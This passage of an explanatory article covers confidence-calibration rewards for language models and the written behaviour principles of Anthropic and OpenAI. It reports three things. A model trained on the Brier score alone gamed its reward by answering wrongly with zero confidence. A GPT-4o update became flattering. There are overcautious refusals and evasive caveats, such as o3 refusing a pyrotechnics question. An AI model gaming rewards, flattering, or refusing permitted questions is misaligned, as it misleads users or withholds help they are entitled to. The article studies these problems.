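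The first c in the formula is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Brier score alone, which got practically every question wrong with almost perfect calibration.

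Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

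| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 percentage points. Since these add up to 100, it must have stated a confidence close to 100% nearly every time. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the error was still 21 percentage points, less than half the first model's.

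Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used a reward mathematically the same as the one above and got fewer confident wrong answers. Its Qwen model achieved this mostly by stating low confidence, while its Llama model used a wider range of confidence levels. Damani and colleagues' model separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50, which is chance, for the model rewarded only for right answers.

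Training on confidence barely changes how many answers are false, and the HotpotQA model was still wrong 38% of the time. Users benefit only if the chatbot shows its confidence or uses it to decide when to answer. The chatbot could decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, and the developer could set a higher threshold for medical questions than for trivia without retraining the model.

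### Written principles

Companies also write documents that describe how their chatbots should behave, and use these documents in training. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be tactful without being dishonest and avoid deliberate vagueness. Claude may decline to answer, but it should do so openly. The constitution also treats needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms as faults. It mostly gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants instead of listing rules, but it sets firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases.

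OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. A user's instructions are normally the clearest sign of that, so a direct question would usually call for a direct answer. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it expects more capable models to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Having less detailed guidance makes compliance harder to check, since two people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and still disagree about whether a particular "it depends" was necessary.

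The GPT-4o update shows that a written principle isn't enough, since the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged flattery. OpenAI concluded that its goals "need to be backed by strong evals" (tests), and promised to treat problems such as flattery and false statements as reasons to block a release.

Some evidence suggests that written principles influence models. When o3 refused the blunter question about pyrotechnics, its reasoning referred to OpenAI's policy and concluded that it had to refuse. But it answered the other version, so it didn't consistently apply the policy it had learned. Anthropic's 2022 assistant became much less evasive when its developers replaced human harmlessness ratings with ratings from a model following written principles, although they hadn't separated the effect of the principles from that of the new ratings.

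OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer needless caveats than its predecessors. This is consistent with the Model Spec's aims, but better general training could have had the same effect. A more convincing test would train two copies of a model identically, except that for only one copy would the document used to train it include a principle against vagueness. Researchers would then ask both copies questions that the original model could answer precisely and count how often each withheld the specific answer.
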